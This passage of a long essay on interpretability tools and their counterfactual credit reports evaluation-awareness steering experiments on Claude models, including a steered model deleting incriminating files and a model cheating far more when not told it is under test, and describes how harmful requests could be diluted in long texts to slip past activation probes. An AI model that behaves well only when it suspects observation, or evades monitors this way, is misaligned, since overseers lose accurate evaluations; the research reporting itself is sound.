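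With the same four prompts, a step size η of 0.1, and *w* and *b* starting at zero, the probe initially gives every prompt a probability of 50%. The first step sets *w* to (0.3, 0.1), one tenth of the steering vector. The test prompts now get 73% and 86%, but the ordinary ones get 62% and 57%, which is too high. The second step therefore lowers *b*. It also reduces the weight on the second entry, which doesn't separate the two groups well. With enough steps, all four prompts end up on the right side of 50%.

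A trained probe takes almost no compute to run. It needs 5,000 multiplications per token for an activation with 5,000 entries, while a model with 10 billion parameters performs roughly 10 billion.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score

Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios where it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of them, and Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none. But in over 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation looked like a test. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, couldn't rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025).

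The researchers put together 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four each came from one pair of short prompts. The simplest was the model's activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus its activation at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

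They then subtracted each vector at every token while the model worked through the scenarios. Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Many also made it misbehave, mostly in 1–5% of scenarios and in 8–9% with the most effective vectors. Ten random SAE features, scaled to the same size, produced no misbehaviour, so the results weren't just the effect of disturbing the model.

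In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had been sharing its confidential techniques with students. A scan was about to expose this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, and in this case it didn't mention a test. With one of the vectors subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

The 8% figure is rough. Eight cases in 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and picking the most effective of 14 vectors pushes the figure up. The effect also depended on the test. Subtracting the vectors raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a test about financial crime.

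The vectors might also have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. If a vector for "this is a test" also contained some of the model's representation of ethical behaviour, subtracting it would make the model less ethical even if suspicion of a test had not been affecting its behaviour. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the prompts used to make the simple vectors didn't mention good or bad conduct. Google DeepMind's team, which treats the case as an example for pragmatic interpretability to follow, raises the same possibility in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and also doubts it.

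Anthropic has some evidence that doesn't depend on steering. Researchers took an earlier version of the model that occasionally misbehaved without any intervention, ran each scenario ten times, and measured how active four of the SAE features were. The features were only slightly more active when the model behaved well, even among responses that didn't mention a test, and they explained a small part of the variation in behaviour.

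Subtracting the vectors in realistic tasks where the model shows no sign of suspicion would also help. If the model misbehaved more there too, the vectors would probably be doing something other than removing suspicion. Impaired reasoning could also explain the misbehaviour. The steered model deleted the files without first discussing the decision, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios, and Anthropic thought the steering might have impaired its reasoning somewhat.

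Even if the vectors worked as intended, the results don't show that Sonnet 4.5 was faking good behaviour. The DeepMind team describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic is more cautious and says that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles. It also found that the steered model behaved about as well as Sonnet 4 or better, so recognising tests could explain only part of the improvement.

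The DeepMind team reports that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, and that SAEs failed to beat it despite years of effort. Anthropic's results support the weaker conclusion that simple vectors did about as well as SAE features. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour: the one from the "fictional scenario" pair and the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Anthropic's researchers had scaled the SAE features to a standard size but not the simple vectors.

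SAEs did make it possible to find four of the features without first guessing that they would involve suspicion, by searching for whatever had become more active on such tests during training. In this case the guess was easy, because the model kept writing that it was being tested.

The researchers also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 without using activations. For every possible next token, they added to Sonnet 4.5's score the amount by which it exceeded Sonnet 4's. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and sooner, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 hadn't mentioned one.

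### The same experiment on later models

The problem soon recurred with Claude Haiku 4.5, which recognised the scenarios in one set of tests so often that Anthropic withheld the full results. In those tests, models could commit blackmail or attempt murder. Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and then on Opus 4.6, where it found modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system's operator.

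Anthropic's assessment, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Claude Opus 4.6*, offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its test results suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, both in tests and in real life, in which case the steering would have disabled a working safeguard. Mowshowitz thinks the second explanation shouldn't be hard to test. Steering also made the model mention tests less, but on some measures it had little effect on the model's unspoken awareness of being tested.

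The method had become more systematic by April 2026, when Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. An automated pipeline wrote many pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Anthropic built control vectors the same way from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. It set the steering strength at a tenth of the typical size of the model's activations, about as high as it could go before the model's output became strange.

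Subtracting the three vectors from an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly helping people with harmful requests. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. The controls had smaller effects, or none distinguishable from chance.

Measuring awareness with a direction worked less well. The researchers built a probe from the average difference between prompts that described a test and prompts that described the same situation without calling it one. They found the probe "somewhat noisy", and its readings agreed only weakly with those from the natural language autoencoder. They trusted the two methods more when both flagged the same transcript. In one such transcript, the model played a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace and refused to help someone buy enriched uranium.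 It cited the dangers of nuclear proliferation and never mentioned that the request might not be real.

Subtracting the same vectors from Opus 4.7 increased deception slightly more than in earlier models, though Anthropic still called the effect modest. In June 2026, Anthropic also called the effect modest in Claude Sonnet 5. It reported, however, that the model mentioned tests significantly more than its predecessors did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use.

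According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, more often expressed suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the tools' readings connected awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do. The score passed the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which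 direction. The objection is fair, because a judge can decide that suspicion influenced a choice without knowing what the model would otherwise have chosen. The steering experiments were an attempt to find that out.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) addresses part of the same question with a much simpler experiment. Models were given a task they could cheat on, with or without an opening line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% but made little difference to Fable 5.1's, which fell from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one task, but adding a single sentence was enough to show that the newer model's conduct depends on whether it thinks someone is testing it.

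It is easier to prompt a model to treat its situation as a test than to prompt it to stop doing so, since adding "this is not a test" might make it more likely to treat the situation as one. The main advantage of steering over changing the prompt here is that it doesn't depend on the model accepting a statement in the prompt as true.

### Contests between SAE features and simpler methods

The Sonnet 4.5 case is a single example. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that Christopher Potts helped to create, compared methods across many concepts. A steered model has to follow an instruction, such as writing a poem, while working in an unrelated concept, such as baseball. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean:

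$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\dfrac1{\text{fluency}}+\dfrac1{\text{instruction}}+\dfrac1{\text{concept}}}$$

An answer with two 2s and a 1 scores 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore can't score well by filling the poem with the word "baseball" until it stops making sense.

Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best, and SAE features did worse than several simple methods. SAE features also did worse at detecting concepts, where subtracting average activations was among the best methods.

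Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the benchmark treated SAEs unfairly because it relied on feature descriptions written by a language model and used one steering strength for every feature. They instead labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own questions. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active mostly on posts with that tag, and on most of those posts. They also chose a separate strength for each feature. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional parameters, but it still performed worse than prompting.

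This shows that bad labels accounted for much of the SAEs' poor performance. But Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that seemed unlikely to steer well and then kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels, so the result doesn't show that an SAE has a good feature for every concept a user might want. Their method also needs labelled texts, and anyone who has those can get a steering vector by subtracting the averages, without training an SAE.

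They also object that comparing steering with prompting is unfair, since developers train chatbots to follow prompts. That training is a good reason to use a prompt for a task like writing a poem about baseball. The comparison is less relevant to uses where a prompt wouldn't work, such as making a model less suspicious.

SAEs have done no better at monitoring. Google DeepMind's team expected its SAE detectors for harmful requests to work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar inputs, but its March 2025 results mostly contradicted this. The team also mentions poor results for SAEs at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).

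Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 classification tasks. They looked for conditions that might favour SAEs, including very few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on SAE features did best on some tasks. But when the researchers chose the best method for each task using only the training data, adding SAE probes to the available methods brought no consistent improvement. This is a good way to compare methods, because one that is occasionally best is of little use if people can't tell beforehand when to choose it.

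The DeepMind team mentions one counterexample, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAE features made better detectors of personal data, such as names and addresses. But the SAE features did worse when all the text was in English. Their advantage may have come from features that respond to the same concept in several languages, which would help a detector work in a language with few training examples. If so, SAEs could be useful for multilingual filters even if they aren't better detectors in general.

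### Using directions to change training

A steering vector changes a model only while someone applies it. Developers usually want a lasting change, and researchers have tried to get one by using directions during training.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated the calculation for character traits. A user supplies the name and description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter people. A language model then writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions likely to bring it out. The researchers collect the studied model's answers under both kinds of instruction and take the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. They did this for flattery, malice and making things up, using two openly available models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

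Movement along one of the vectors during fine-tuning correlated with a change in the corresponding trait, so a developer could detect the change from the activations. Before training, the researchers could also measure how far a set of training examples pointed along a vector, and so identify data likely to cause unwanted changes.

One surprising use of these vectors was to add a bad trait on purpose during training. Suppose some training data would make a model more malicious. If researchers add the malice vector to the activations throughout training, the model can already produce the malicious examples, so training changes its parameters less to fit them. When the researchers remove the vector afterwards, the model is less malicious than it would otherwise have been. This preserved the models' general abilities better than subtracting the vector after training.

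Casademunt, Juang and colleagues did the opposite and deleted unwanted concepts during training. Their method removes the part of each activation that lies along the concept's direction:

$$h'=h-\frac{h\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

With the vector (3, 1) from the earlier example, the activation (4, 3) becomes (−0.5, 1.5), which is perpendicular to (3, 1) and so has no component along the concept's direction. The model can't use the concept to fit the training data, so it has to find another way to do the task. The 2025 paper reports that this cut misaligned answers from emergent misalignment by a factor of ten, without making the model worse at the task it was training on.

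SAEs were more useful here than in the contests. The researchers needed to know which concepts the training data would encourage, and they found candidates with either an SAE or principal component analysis, a much older method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. A person then read examples and decided which directions to delete. Both methods worked, so even this success doesn't show that an SAE was necessary.

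These methods also carry the risk Dario Amodei warned about when he advised companies not to train on their interpretability tools. A model that can't use one direction during training might learn to represent the same concept along another, where a probe built from the original direction would miss it. A developer would need a separate test, such as observing the model's behavior, to check that the trait is gone.

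### Probes in misuse filters

By 2026, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had deployed probes in products to detect dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, while the model was answering them. When there are millions of conversations, this is cheaper than having a second language model read every one, because a probe reuses activations that the first model has to compute anyway.

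*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. The larger classifier runs on only a small part of the traffic, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe. It used about one-fortieth of the computing power needed to run a large classifier on every exchange. It refused about 0.05% of real traffic and held up well in 1,700 hours of attempts to break it.

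*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) focuses on how probes fail. The probes worked on short inputs like those they were trained on, but had trouble with very long ones. One reason is that when a probe averages its score over all the tokens, harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and the rest score 0, a text of 100 tokens averages 5, but one of 10,000 tokens averages 0.05. An attacker could therefore hide a harmful request in a long document.

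Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off the probe, a text of 100 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a text of 100,000 tokens 63% of the time. The DeepMind researchers designed new probes that combine the scores in ways that work better on long texts, but they also had to train on more varied examples to handle long conversations and deliberate attacks. Like Anthropic, they got the best results for the computing cost by having a language model check the uncertain cases. Public versions of Gemini now use probes of this kind.

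Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Anthropic also has Claude assess each conversation for harm right after answering. This monitor doesn't read activations. On Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. It marks conversations for later review but doesn't block them.

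A 1% error rate matters a lot when harm is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would contain 1,000 harmful ones. The monitor would catch 780 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. That accuracy may be acceptable when a second system checks the flags, but not when each flag blocks a user. A monitor with a 0.05% error rate would interrupt about 500 harmless conversations in the same million.

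Complete filtering systems still block some legitimate users. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity, knowing it would block some harmless requests. In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks, according to Help Net Security, and said the protection was just as strong. That figure covers the whole safeguard system, so it doesn't show how well the probes work on their own.

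Probes are the most widely deployed of the white-box tools that AI companies have described publicly, and among the simplest. Specialists have used attribution graphs, SAEs and natural language autoencoders to investigate particular models before release, whereas a misuse probe can run on every message. This is partly because probes need little compute and partly because the task suits them unusually well. Developers know what a dangerous request looks like and can write thousands of examples to train a probe on.

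Nobody has a comparable set of examples of a model scheming against its developers. Researchers can train a probe on model organisms or on models they have told to lie, but the probe may learn to recognise those artificial cases and miss real scheming. The noisy probe for test awareness in Mythos Preview shows how much harder monitoring gets when researchers are trying to detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested and can't be sure which labels are correct.

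## Whether the tools needed the reverse-engineering programme

The misuse filters for Claude and Gemini rely on linear probes, which are older than the reverse-engineering programme. Alain and Bengio introduced them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), four years before Chris Olah and other OpenAI researchers first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in public. The idea therefore didn't come from the programme, though the programme may have trained some of the people who turned probes into a product.

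Three questions help to estimate how much of a tool's value depended on the programme:

- Did the tool exist before the programme started?
- Did people outside the programme reach it independently?
- Does it rely on a result that only the programme produced?

If a tool existed before the programme, the programme deserves credit only for improving it. If outsiders developed the tool independently, the programme may have brought it forward, but probably not by much. The programme is most likely to have made a large difference to tools that rely on its results.

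Suppose a tool is equally useful every year until AGI arrives, *H* years after the programme produces it. If the tool would otherwise have appeared *t* years later, the counterfactual share is

$$\text{share}=\frac{t}{H}\qquad(t\le H)$$

If the programme makes a tool arrive one year early, its share of the credit is 10% if AGI is ten years away and 50% if AGI is two years away. People who expect AGI soon should therefore give the programme more credit for speeding up tools. The formula fails if nearly all of a tool's value comes just before AGI arrives, because a delay then loses almost none of that value unless it makes the tool arrive too late for that period.

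### Two research communities

The answers also depend on who counts as part of the programme. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that studied language models separately. By 2016, researchers in natural language processing were publishing analyses of what networks learn about grammar, and they held their first workshop on such analyses in 2018.

Olah came from computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. He called his work on circuits "mechanistic" to distinguish it from them. His approach was new in computer vision, but when the researchers around him turned to language models in 2021, they were continuing work that NLP researchers had begun.

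Many of the people who joined mechanistic interpretability research came from outside machine learning and worried that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against publishing at all because it might speed up AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. When its members began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were rediscovering old methods such as probing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the dispute as ending well, with both sides reconsidering their methods and borrowing from each other.

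Saphra and Wiegreffe aren't neutral, since they come from the older community and cite some of their own papers as precedents. But the publication dates mostly support their argument.

Their history also shows why a researcher's social circle is a poor guide to whether reverse-engineering deserves credit for a tool. One of their examples of the newcomers ignoring earlier work is a complaint about a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others, but Hendrycks is among the harshest critics of reverse-engineering. The label "mechanistic interpretability" has also spread to tools that predate it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentator's personal guide to the field, begins its list of techniques with linear probes. The test here is whether somebody developed a tool because they were trying to reverse-engineer networks.

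### Probes, concept vectors and steering

Alain and Bengio wanted to understand networks. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each layer of an image network and found that the categories were easier to separate in deeper layers. But probing means looking for a known property in the activations, while reverse engineering means choosing a part of the network and working out what it does. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat them as different approaches.

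Concept vectors also came before the reverse-engineering programme. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim and colleagues let users define a concept by giving examples of it after a network was trained, then turned those examples into a direction in activation space. They tried this on ordinary image classifiers and a medical system. They also suggested that future researchers try to find concepts automatically, as SAEs later did.

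Steering has several ancestors. Word-vector arithmetic, of the "king" and "queen" kind, became popular in 2013, and researchers later used similar directions to edit the pictures that image generators produce. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) applied the idea inside GPT-2. For each sentence *x*, its authors, Subramani and colleagues, searched for a vector *z* that would make the unchanged model produce that sentence:

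$$\hat z=\arg\max_z\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},z)$$

The sum measures how likely the model is to write each token *x*<sub>t</sub>, given the previous tokens, when *z* is added to its activations. Finding the best *z* takes many small adjustments, and the researchers had to repeat the search for every sentence.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) replaced the search with subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. This was a big practical improvement, but it built on the earlier work, which the paper cites as a reason to expect steering to work best in the middle layers.

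About two months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, presented similar methods for reading and changing concepts such as honesty. They called their approach, inspired by cognitive neuroscience, "top-down". The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with trying to break a network into individual units. The researchers instead give the network contrasting inputs and look for differences across a population of neurons.

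Two such papers within a few months suggest that steering was about to appear anyway, though both groups could have read the programme's work on features as directions. But word vectors had already given people a reason to try adding directions, and Subramani and colleagues had already done so in a language model. Without the programme, simple steering would probably have arrived within about a year of when it did.

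### Dictionaries of features

The mathematics of sparse autoencoders is older still. Olshausen and Field used sparse coding in 1996 to represent natural images as combinations of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. NLP researchers later did the same with word vectors. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun and colleagues extended this to transformers, describing each activation as a "sparse linear superposition" of basic elements. Non-negative sparse coding, the method they used, usually minimises

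$$\sum_x\left(\lVert x-\Phi\alpha_x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\alpha_x\rVert_1\right),\qquad \alpha_x\ge 0$$

This is the loss of a simple SAE in other symbols, with the dictionary Φ in place of *W*<sub>dec</sub> and the strengths α<sub>x</sub> in place of *f*. The methods differ mainly in how they find the strengths. Sparse coding searches for the best ones separately for every activation, while an SAE learns an encoder that calculates them in one step. That makes SAEs much easier to use on billions of activations, but somewhat less accurate.

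By 2021, someone had already trained a dictionary on a transformer and tried to interpret its entries by reading the texts that activated them most. The programme still seems to deserve some credit, because the 2021 paper didn't start a wave of research. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Anthropic's SAE results did that in 2023. The programme's superposition hypothesis had given a reason to expect such dictionaries to exist. A company that only needed a monitor would have trained a probe, but the programme's researchers wanted dictionaries enough to use a lot of computing power on them.

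Cunningham and colleagues published their SAE paper at about the same time as Anthropic, but their work wasn't independent of the reverse-engineering programme, because they were also trying to undo superposition. However, language models became far more capable and popular between 2021 and 2023, so sparse coding might have attracted more attention by then even without the programme.

One could also object that SAEs aren't reverse-engineering. The DeepMind team takes this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* because SAEs leave too much error and describe what a model represents, not how it computes. That is a fair description of the finished tool, but the goal of reverse-engineering models still explains why the team took up SAEs.

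### Swapping activations between runs

Researchers find circuits mainly by activation patching, copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Nanda's popular guide to the field credited the method to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues. The Circuits articles also began in 2020, and NLP researchers had already been checking their findings with other interventions since at least 2018.

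The programme contributed by making such checks more common. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that its papers on attention heads supported their claims with causal tests more often than earlier papers had.

Some of the more rigorous theory came from outside the programme. Causal abstraction, for example, defines when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a more detailed one. Potts credits it with improving steering inside language models. Researchers who use this theory have proposed that a mechanistic explanation should cover the whole path from input to output. Most of the programme's early work falls short of that standard, including the work on induction heads, which explains only one step in how a model continues a repeated pattern.

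### Graphs, crosscoders and verbal descriptions

Even the term "attribution graph" predates Anthropic's version. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) used it for graphs of an image classifier, in which the points were highly active neurons and the lines were their most influential connections. The graph for tench, a yellow-brown fish, included neurons that responded to scales and to fish.

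Those graphs were as ambiguous as the single neurons they were built from, whereas Anthropic's use features from a cross-layer transcoder. To build them, the researchers needed a reason to look for features in superposition, a way to train large dictionaries, and the idea of replacing a layer's computation with a dictionary. All three came largely from the programme. Someone who only wanted to detect bad behaviour would have had little reason to train a substitute for every MLP layer.

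The DeepMind team prefers simple methods, but it says attribution graphs should be a standard tool wherever somebody has already trained the transcoders. Those transcoders are a benefit of the reverse-engineering programme, because pragmatic researchers might never have trained them.

Crosscoders have a similar history. Since at least 2017, researchers had measured how similar two networks' representations were, but an overall similarity score doesn't show which concepts differ. Crosscoders do show this, and Anthropic developed them in 2024 by modifying SAEs, so the programme deserves most of the credit for them. The DeepMind team has found that they share the strengths and weaknesses of SAEs. Crosscoders often do no better than methods of comparing models that take much less compute.

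Methods that put activations into words depend much less on the programme. The logit lens dates from 2020, and its critics compare it to older probes because it reveals little about causes. By December 2025, Google DeepMind could cite two groups, Pan et al. and Li et al., that had trained models to take in activations and write interpretations of them. Anthropic published its natural language autoencoder the following May, and Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. A natural language autoencoder mostly needs a language model good enough to write the descriptions, which AI companies were going to build anyway. It doesn't contain a feature dictionary or a circuit.

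It is harder to say whether anyone would have wanted such descriptions without the programme. Most of the people who built these methods already worked on interpretability, so the field's ambitions may have influenced their discoveries, even though they made them independently of one another.

### Confidence, software and people

The programme may have done more for these tools indirectly than by inventing them. For example, it made researchers more confident that concepts correspond to directions. Work on word vectors had suggested this, but the programme's researchers found directions for more complicated things, such as refusing harmful requests. This gives engineers good reason to try a steering vector early.

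This confidence has also misled people. The DeepMind team says that while working on SAEs in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that they would make it easier to steer a model against an abstract concept such as awareness of being tested. Anthropic's results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't support this.

Shared software and dictionaries are a more definite contribution. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI released SAEs for every layer of Llama 3 8B, so other researchers didn't have to train their own. Researchers outside the programme would have had little reason to train such dictionaries, but they do share their own work. Hohman and colleagues released *Summit* as open-source software that runs in a web browser, and Zou and colleagues published their code.

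The reverse-engineering programme's most important contribution to these tools may be the people it trained. The DeepMind team writes that steering Sonnet 4.5 was "a project best done by mech interp researchers, despite not being mech interp". Subtracting two activations to get a steering vector is easy, but it takes more experience to choose a suitable strength, compare the vector with random ones, and notice when steering has damaged the model's reasoning.

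Many newcomers learn such skills at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. In one MATS project that the DeepMind team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model's predictions at each token with those of the base model it came from. The biggest differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could continue such a sentence fairly well when given the opening words.

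They guessed that reasoning training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used a steering vector to make it backtrack at points determined by the reasoning model. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

People also carry skills from one tool to the next. Kantamneni and Engels led the 2025 comparison of SAEs with ordinary probes. Kantamneni later worked on Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, and Engels worked on the probes for Gemini.

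Some interpretability researchers would have been just as good without the programme. The DeepMind team suspects that safety researchers who liked experimental science were already more likely to choose the field, so the programme may have attracted skilled people more than it trained them. NLP researchers also knew how to work with activations, and companies could have hired more of them.

The strongest argument for the programme is that its ambition attracted people who would otherwise not have studied the insides of models. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit these newcomers with making interpretability popular, and quote a Cornell professor who found that it was the topic prospective PhD students were most excited about. Charities concerned about AI risk also gave millions of dollars in grants. Without the programme, the field would have been much smaller if those students and donors had gone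 elsewhere.

Interpretability research can influence engineers even when it doesn't aim to reverse-engineer models. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) analysed citations among more than 185,000 papers and surveyed 138 people in NLP. It found that other NLP researchers often cited interpretability and analysis work, built on its findings and considered it important for progress. The study started from papers at two NLP conferences where the newer mechanistic interpretability community seldom published, so its results mostly describe the older NLP interpretability community. Citations also can't show what researchers would have done without the papers they cited.

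The separation between the communities probably did some harm too. By 2019, NLP researchers knew that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they had begun to insist on proper baselines. The DeepMind team learned a similar lesson about SAEs years later. If the programme had developed within the older field, it might have compared its tools with simpler ones sooner.

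### Estimates of the counterfactual share

The estimates below are rough judgements. For the tools, they assume ten useful years before AGI, so each year of delay counts for 10%. With five useful years, the percentages would double, up to 100%.

| Tool | Earliest antecedent | What the programme added | Counterfactual share and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Linear probes, 2016 | People who adapted them to large models | Under 10%; high confidence |
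| Concept and steering vectors | Word-vector arithmetic, 2013; concept vectors, 2017 | More evidence that concepts are directions | About 10%; fairly high confidence |
| Activation patching | Two papers from 2020 | Routine use in the search for circuits | About 10%; fairly high confidence |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse coding, 1996; first used on transformers by 2021 | The superposition hypothesis, very large dictionaries, open releases | 30–60%; low confidence |
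| Attribution graphs | Graphs of neurons in image models, 2019 | Transcoders and graphs of features | 50–90%; moderate confidence |
| Crosscoders | Similarity scores for two networks, 2017 | A shared dictionary for two models | 50–90%; moderate confidence |
| Verbal descriptions of activations | Logit lens, 2020 | Researchers who wanted to read activations | 10–30%; low confidence |
| Trained researchers | NLP interpretability, from 2016 | Recruitment, mentoring and funding | 20–50%; very low confidence |

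So far, the tools that owe most to the programme are not the most useful ones, but the programme may still have added more value through them. If probes were worth 100 and the programme deserved 5% of the credit, it would have added 5. If attribution graphs were worth 10 and it deserved 70%, it would have added 7. These values are invented, but they show why the programme's contribution can't be judged by listing the most popular tools or noting how old those tools are.

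New evidence could change several of these estimates. Researchers could train a dictionary on a current model using the 2021 method and as much computing power as is used to train a modern SAE. If auditors found the dictionary as helpful as the SAE, the programme would deserve less credit for the design of SAEs, though it could still deserve credit for making people want them. The estimate for steering should rise if it turned out that the people who developed activation addition got the idea from work on superposition. The estimates for attribution graphs and crosscoders should fall if a group with no interest in reverse-engineering built something equivalent, for instance to debug a commercial model.

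To test whether the tools depended on people the programme recruited or trained, a funder could ask researchers who now build safety tools why they entered the field and what they would have done otherwise. They might overstate the programme's influence in hindsight, so the funder could also give teams trained in circuits research, in NLP and in ordinary machine learning the same task, such as steering a new model so that it doesn't recognise when it is being tested. If the teams did equally well, the programme would have contributed mainly by recruiting researchers rather than training them.

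## How the spinoff argument fared in spaceflight, particle physics and genomics

Supporters of space travel and particle accelerators cited spinoffs decades before anyone tried to reverse-engineer a neural network. Economists and rival scientists have had time to check these claims, and many of the best-known ones turned out to be wrong or badly exaggerated.

### Weinberg's criteria

In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave an early version of the advice to fund spinoffs directly. Governments could no longer afford everything scientists wanted to do, so he proposed rules for choosing between fields. His two internal criteria were whether a field was ripe for progress and whether its scientists were good. He thought an expensive field also had to be justified to outsiders by its technological, scientific or social merit.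 Scientific merit, for him, mainly meant how much a field helped neighboring sciences.

He agreed that spinoffs, then called "fallout", were not uncommon, but thought that waiting for one field to solve another's technical problem was "rather overrated". Most basic research that helps a technology has a fairly obvious connection to it from the start.

On these criteria, Weinberg gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit. He rated high-energy physics poorly, even though he credited it with very fast electronics and better ways of focusing particle beams. He complained mainly that it occupied brilliant people who could have contributed more elsewhere. He marked down human spaceflight for being remote from both human affairs and the rest of science.

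Weinberg accepted that nobody can foresee which discoveries will be useful. He pointed out that when Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, nobody guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules. He thought this was a reason to fund many small projects on their internal merits alone, but that a project taking a large share of a country's money and scientists needs a better justification than the chance of an unexpected use.

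In a second article, published in 1964, Weinberg argued that research aimed at a practical goal belongs in the budget for that goal. If a government has $200 million a year to slow population growth in India, for example, research on contraception should compete for that money with handing out existing contraceptives, not with research on the genetic code. Basic research that supports an applied field could then be funded as a fixed overhead on that field's budget.

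In *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), even Victor Weisskopf, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN, accepted the three external criteria, though he disagreed with Weinberg on another point.

### NASA's rates of return

NASA often gets credit for Teflon, Velcro and the powdered drink Tang, which it made more famous but didn't invent. A DuPont chemist discovered Teflon in 1938, a Swiss engineer invented Velcro in the 1940s, and General Foods was selling Tang before astronauts drank it.

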